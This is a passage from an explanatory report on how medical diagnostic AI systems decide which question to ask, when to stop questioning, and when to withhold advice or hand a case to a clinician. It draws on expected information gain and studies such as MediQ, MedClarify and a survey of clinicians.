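Suppose a system gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and stops asking questions once one diagnosis reaches 80%. It can choose between two questions. Of patients with A, 90% would answer yes to the first question, compared with 10% of patients with B or C. For the second question, 60% of patients with A would answer yes, compared with 50% of patients with B or C.

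Expected information gain measures the difference between the two questions. It starts from entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread over the diagnoses:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The three diagnoses have an entropy of 1.49 bits. The gain from a yes-or-no question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each answer weighted by how likely it is:

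expected gain = entropy now − (chance of yes × entropy after yes + chance of no × entropy after no)

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 55% |
| A, B and C after a yes | 90%, 6%, 4% | 55%, 27%, 18% |
| A, B and C after a no | 10%, 54%, 36% | 44%, 33%, 22% |
| Expected gain | 0.53 bits | 0.007 bits |

The system's confidence is 50% before either question, so a rule based on confidence treats the two questions alike, but only the first is worth asking. A yes would raise its confidence above 80%. A no would leave it with only 54% confidence in B, but would nearly rule out A. The system could then look for a question that separates B from C.

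Suppose the system has only questions like the second one, with independent answers. It would need eight yeses in a row to reach 80% confidence. A patient who had A would face about 70 questions on average. For most patients with B or C, the questions would never end, because none of them distinguishes B from C, so confidence in B can't rise above 60%.

One weakness of expected information gain is that it treats all diagnoses as equally important. Suppose a man with chest pain has a 55% chance of a strained chest wall, a 40% chance of reflux and a 5% chance of a heart attack. If 90% of patients with a strained chest wall and 10% of other patients answer yes to a question, asking it has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. A blood test that is positive in 90% of heart attacks and 10% of other patients has an expected gain of only 0.12 bits. But a positive blood test would raise the chance of a heart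 attack to 32%, and a negative one would lower it to 0.6%. Under the threshold model, the blood test result is the one that could change what the doctor does.

### MediQ: letting a model decline to answer

In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) were among the first to test confidence rules of this kind on LLMs. They turned multiple-choice exam questions and skin cases into consultations. The model started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A simulated patient, also an LLM, answered its questions from the full record.

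The system wrote an initial assessment of the case, including what information was missing, and then judged whether it was confident enough to answer. If it wasn't, it asked the patient one short question, added the reply to the record and judged its confidence again. Once it was confident enough, it chose an answer. The table shows the percentage of cases that two of the models got right under different conditions.

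| Model and cases | Answers at once | Free to ask | Best confidence rule | Whole case given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 45.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3-70B, exam questions | 58.5 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5, skin cases | 53.6 | 45.0 | 59.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, skin cases | 60.7 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 82.1 |

Simply telling the models that they could ask questions usually made them less accurate. In most cases they asked none, and when they did ask, they often repeated a question or asked for something the record didn't contain. Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote the rest as a paragraph, turning each unanswerable question into a statement that the information was unavailable. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points higher than when the model answered at once. The replies therefore contained useful information,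 but the model had trouble using it when it was presented as a conversation.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports a similar problem in the game of twenty questions. Models whose questions had similar expected information gain still differed a good deal in how often they found the answer, because some made poor use of the replies.

Li and colleagues did better by separating the confidence check from the question. Their best version had the model explain its doubt in a sentence and rate its confidence on a five-point scale, do this three times, and then average the ratings. With GPT-3.5, it scored 8 points higher on the exam questions than the version that could ask but didn't have to. The 22.3% improvement given in the abstract is relative.

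As the researchers raised the required confidence, the system asked more questions, which made conversations longer, and its accuracy rose until it levelled off. When they ignored confidence and set a fixed number of questions for every patient, accuracy fell once that number passed a certain point. They tried many cut-offs and reported the best one, so the gains on the exam questions are probably somewhat overstated.

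The written explanation seems to have helped mainly with the choice of question. On its own it did little to improve the decision about when to stop, but the questions improved when the step that wrote them was given the explanation. In one example, the explanation included the fact that the patient had listed medications but had not mentioned any liver disease. The next question was about yellow skin and dark urine, which a rating of "somewhat unconfident" would not have prompted.

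Many LLMs still commit to a diagnosis too early. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that some models, despite being told to wait, chose an answer after seeing only the question and the options, before any facts about the patient. Withholding the diagnostic question until all the information had arrived largely solved the problem, but in a real consultation someone first has to decide that the information is complete.

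### MedClarify: choosing the question

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built a system that uses expected information gain to choose its questions. It repeats four steps:

1. An LLM lists five possible diagnoses and rates its confidence in each.
2. The LLM writes questions that would count against the leading diagnosis and in favour of one of the others, plus one that explores diseases not on the list.
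3. For each question, the LLM imagines a yes and a no and writes a new list of diagnoses for each. The system scores the question by how much the two lists would change the picture, and asks the one with the highest score.
4. The system updates its confidence with the patient's reply.

The AI system stops after ten questions, or earlier if its confidence in one diagnosis exceeds 97% or the leading diagnosis is more than 85 points ahead of the second.

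The exploratory question is a sensible safeguard against leaving out the right diagnosis. In one example, a 50-year-old man had severe lower chest pain caused by an inflamed pancreas. A simpler system asked ten questions, mostly about the heart and lungs, and settled on acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or drunk alcohol, and reached the right diagnosis.

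Information gain makes up half of each question's score. Another 35% rewards questions whose two answers would lead to unrelated kinds of disease, and 15% rewards keeping several possibilities open. The score does not include how dangerous a disease is, although Wong and colleagues stress that doctors have to exclude emergencies.

The system's formula for information gain also differs from the standard one in giving a yes and a no equal weight, however unlikely one of them is. With the three diagnoses from the worked example, suppose that 10% of patients with A have a certain finding and nobody else does. A yes would settle the diagnosis, but 95% of patients would say no. The true gain is 0.05 bits, but equal weights give 0.73, which would rank this question above the good one. The other parts of the score may partly correct for this.

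MedClarify's method of updating its confidence is also questionable. In the paper's example, a 17-year-old girl has abdominal pain, and the LLM's first ratings give menstrual cramps 44% of the total. After she confirms that the pain is crampy, the LLM rates the diagnoses again and gives cramps 40%. MedClarify multiplies the old ratings by the new ones and arrives at 59%. Wong and colleagues do this so that earlier evidence still counts. But the LLM is given the whole case each time, so the multiplication counts the early findings twice, much as the Danish doctors did with the dipstick.

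Wong and colleagues tested the system on 469 cases with a simulated patient, using Llama-3.3-70B. They hid everything except the patient's demographics and main symptom. The table shows how often the leading diagnosis was right. The plain questioner also asked up to ten questions but did not score them.

| Source of cases | Answers at once | Plain questioner | MedClarify | Whole case given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
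| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 8.7% | 28.0% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| MediQ | 26.0% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| MedQA exam questions | 15.2% | 44.3% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. MedClarify was on average 26.9 points more accurate than answering without asking questions, but only 5.7 points more accurate than the plain questioner. The first gap means about 32% fewer errors. The paper's introduction gives 48%, which doesn't match its own tables. Some of the 5.7 points may come from the different way of updating confidence rather than from better questions. MedClarify's confidence was also closer to its accuracy, with an average gap of 16 points, against 37 for the plain questioner.

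MedClarify saved less than one question per case, averaging 8.96 against 9.81. Most of its consultations probably ran to the limit of ten questions, so its confidence rule rarely ended one. When Wong and colleagues cut the limit to five and tried three models, MedClarify was less accurate than the plain questioner in four of nine comparisons. Its advantage seems to depend on being allowed many questions, although they describe the results as consistent.

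MedClarify's lead was also smaller with the strongest model, GPT-5.1. With ten questions, the lead was 1.2 to 2.3 points, or two to three patients in each set of cases. A stronger model may already choose reasonable questions without a formula.

The simulated patient made the task easier than it would be in a clinic because it had the full record, including laboratory results and scans, and could report them when asked. A real patient can describe symptoms but seldom knows test results, and often nobody has done the tests yet. In a separate experiment, Wong and colleagues hid one kind of information at a time. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points without laboratory results and 16.6 without imaging, compared with 7.2 without symptoms and 1.1 without past illnesses. A system that only asks questions, as AMIE did in Boston, can't obtain the information that mattered most in that experiment.

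### Other ways to end the questions

*MoBayes* (2026) describes a system in which a statistical program, separate from the LLM, tracks the probability of each disease and picks the question with the largest expected information gain. The LLM only puts the question into words. The program must ask a minimum number of questions. After that, it gives a diagnosis as soon as one disease's probability passes a cut-off. If it reaches the maximum number of questions first, it declines to diagnose. An operator can lower the cut-off so that more patients get a diagnosis, or raise it so that fewer diagnoses are wrong.

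The maximum number of questions prevents endless questioning, but a system could still use all of them on things that don't matter. It would be better to stop as soon as the best remaining question would add almost nothing, regardless of how confident the system is.

Some designers use simpler substitutes for information gain. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes a system that has to collect findings until a points total passes a threshold before it diagnoses. The paper presents this as a rough version of expected information gain, on the grounds that answers on a topic nobody has raised are the least predictable and so reduce uncertainty the most. But an unpredictable answer isn't always informative. In the worked example, the answer to the second question is almost a coin toss, yet it provides only 0.007 bits of information.

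### Showing advice only when the system is sure

A system that advises a doctor can use its confidence to decide whether to offer advice. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, simulated this with two small models, MedGemma and Qwen2-VL, that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. The researchers first trained the models to give more realistic confidence ratings. As part of this training, they replaced the image with a black square and taught the models to lower their confidence by as much as their accuracy fell. Few other methods directly teach a model to be less confident when information is missing.

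In the simulated clinic, the model's confidence had to reach 6 out of 10 before the doctor saw its advice. On the easiest set of questions, the trained MedGemma gave 71 correct and 3 wrong recommendations per 100 patients and withheld the rest. Qwen2-VL gave 45 correct and 3 wrong. The threshold kept errors low, but it also withheld many recommendations, including correct ones.

The hardest set shows the limits of a cut-off. After training, MedGemma gave wrong advice to 25 of 100 patients, down from 76, but its AUROC on these questions was 0.51, so its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. It had become less confident in general, and the advice it still gave was probably wrong about three times in four, as before.

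Senoglu and colleagues also simulated the reverse arrangement, in which the model handles most cases and refers those with low confidence to a human reviewer. With the cut-off at 3, the trained MedGemma referred 10.6% of the easiest cases, and 91.5% of those were real errors. But about half of the model's errors had higher confidence ratings and would have gone unreviewed. Qwen2-VL flagged only 29% of its errors. No clinicians took part in either simulation, so it is unknown how doctors would respond to the advice or to its absence.

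A doctor could take an AI's silence to mean that its confidence is low, that its diagnosis matches the doctor's, or that it found nothing wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment on personal finance decisions in which people choose first and then see either advice or the words "No advice available." The instructions tell them that any advice they see reflects high confidence. This explains the silence, but it could also make them less critical of the advice they get.

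### A pathology tool that took less initiative when unsure

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021) built Impetus, an early tool with more than two confidence levels, and described it in *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists*. Impetus examined microscope slides of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread there. It assigned each slide one of three confidence levels by counting how many small patches of the image looked like tumour and how many were doubtful.

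| AI confidence | What the AI did | What the pathologist did |
|---|---|---|
| High | Marked the slide as diagnosed | Accepted the result or reopened the slide |
| Middle | Filled in a suggested diagnosis | Confirmed or corrected it |
| Low | Showed the plain slide | Diagnosed it without help |

Eight pathologists with 1 to 43 years of experience each tried it on 12 slides. They quickly accepted confident diagnoses of large tumours, which are easy to see. When the AI marked a slide as negative, they usually still examined it themselves. One said, "I still felt like I had to look at those to confirm." The suggested diagnoses at the middle level had no noticeable effect.

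The pathologists had good reason to treat the two results differently. One group of tumour cells is enough to call a slide positive, but a negative diagnosis means there are no tumour cells anywhere on it. A missed cancer can also do more harm than a second look at a healthy slide. Gu and colleagues recommend that the tool show the most suspicious areas even on slides it calls negative, so that the pathologist knows where to check.

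It is also unclear from the published rules how a negative slide could get a high rating, because they require more than 200 patches that look like tumour. That requirement suits only slides with large tumours. The study was too small to show whether the tool improved accuracy or saved time.

### When a case passes to a clinician

A rule for handing cases over would state the level of confidence that triggers a handover, who receives the case and how quickly. No diagnostic system in everyday use seems to have a published one. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper that examined four widely cited medical AI models in use and found that none could withhold an answer. It also describes a trial in which an algorithm prescribed a drug for transplant patients and physicians could veto its decisions. With a veto, the physician has to look for the doubtful cases.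 The physician who watched AMIE's conversations in Boston could also step in, but the timing didn't depend on the system's confidence.

AI is further ahead in prescribing than in diagnosis. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe, most of them from one university hospital system, about what such an agent should be required to do. Of these clinicians, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without a mechanism that passes low-confidence cases to a clinician.

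This supports the mechanism less than it seems to, because more than 83% of the respondents opposed letting AI write new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, and someone who opposes it altogether could also choose that answer. But respondents did care whether the AI's confidence was reliable. They rated an agent with well-calibrated confidence as safer than one that never hands cases over (3.71 on a 5-point scale), and an agent with poorly calibrated confidence as less safe (2.06).

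They disagreed about who should set the cut-off. Regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies together got 59.5% of the votes, and AI companies got 5.3%. The cut-off determines how many errors reach patients and how many cases reach clinicians, and a company that sells the system has reasons to send clinicians fewer cases.

LaRocco and colleagues also asked what the clinician should see in two scenarios. When the evidence didn't clearly favour any treatment, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the AI had data on too few similar patients, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. The shift makes sense, because suggestions from a system that lacks the relevant data could mislead a clinician who tends to defer to it. These are stated preferences, and nobody has tested whether clinicians decide better with one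 display than with the other.

### What the studies of doctors support

Designers could draw four recommendations from the research on doctors, though the kind of evidence behind them varies. Some studies tested doctors together with AI or relied on arithmetic that applies to any decision-maker, while others describe habits that an AI system may not share.

A system should distinguish missing information, missing knowledge and cases that are ambiguous even with every finding. If it is missing a finding, such as whether the patient has a fever, it should ask. If it was trained on too few patients with a rare disease, another question won't help and it should pass the case on. If the case would be ambiguous even with every finding, it should show the clinician the options. A single confidence score can't separate these situations, and neither could the doctors' ratings in Bern.

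That is only an analogy, and no study described here compared doctors who separated the two kinds of doubt with doctors who didn't. The better evidence comes from tests of LLMs. Asking a model directly whether it needed more information, as Nazzal did, worked well when findings were missing but poorly when strong evidence conflicted. A separate question about conflicting findings would be easy to add.

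A rule that weighs the harm of missing a disease has firmer support, because the threshold model applies whoever makes the decision. In the earlier worked example, testing was worthwhile at probabilities of disease as low as 5.4%. A system with a single confidence cut-off of 80% would stop without testing at a probability of 10%, because it would be 90% sure that the disease was absent. It needs a separate cut-off for each dangerous disease, and somebody has to decide how bad each error is. The French physicians who were 84% sure when they dismissed urgent headaches show that doctors need such a rule too.

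The evidence for recording the doctor's view first is more mixed, although it comes from doctors using AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no clear difference to physicians' overall scores, so the better reason to record the doctor's view first is that agreement means more when the two opinions are independent. To keep them independent, the system should also form its opinion before it sees the doctor's, because the AI's list in that trial seems to have moved towards the physician's. The drawback, raised by Kourtidis and colleagues, is that people who have just stated how sure they are may be reluctant to change their minds.

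People sometimes gather more information than they need. The Berlin students ordered most of the available tests when asking was free, and Oskamp's judges gained more confidence than accuracy from extra reading. The comparison with AI systems is loose, because an AI system has no reason to get tired of asking, but the simulated oral examinations and MediQ's long fixed lists of questions suggest that AI systems can also ask needless questions.

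A limit on the number of questions is crude because it blocks useful questions along with useless ones. Under the threshold model, the system would assign each question or test a burden, small for asking about a fever and large for a CT scan, and ask only when the answer could change the next step enough to justify that burden. When no remaining question meets that standard, the system should stop, even if it is only 50% sure, and hand the case to a clinician with its list of diagnoses and its reason for stopping.
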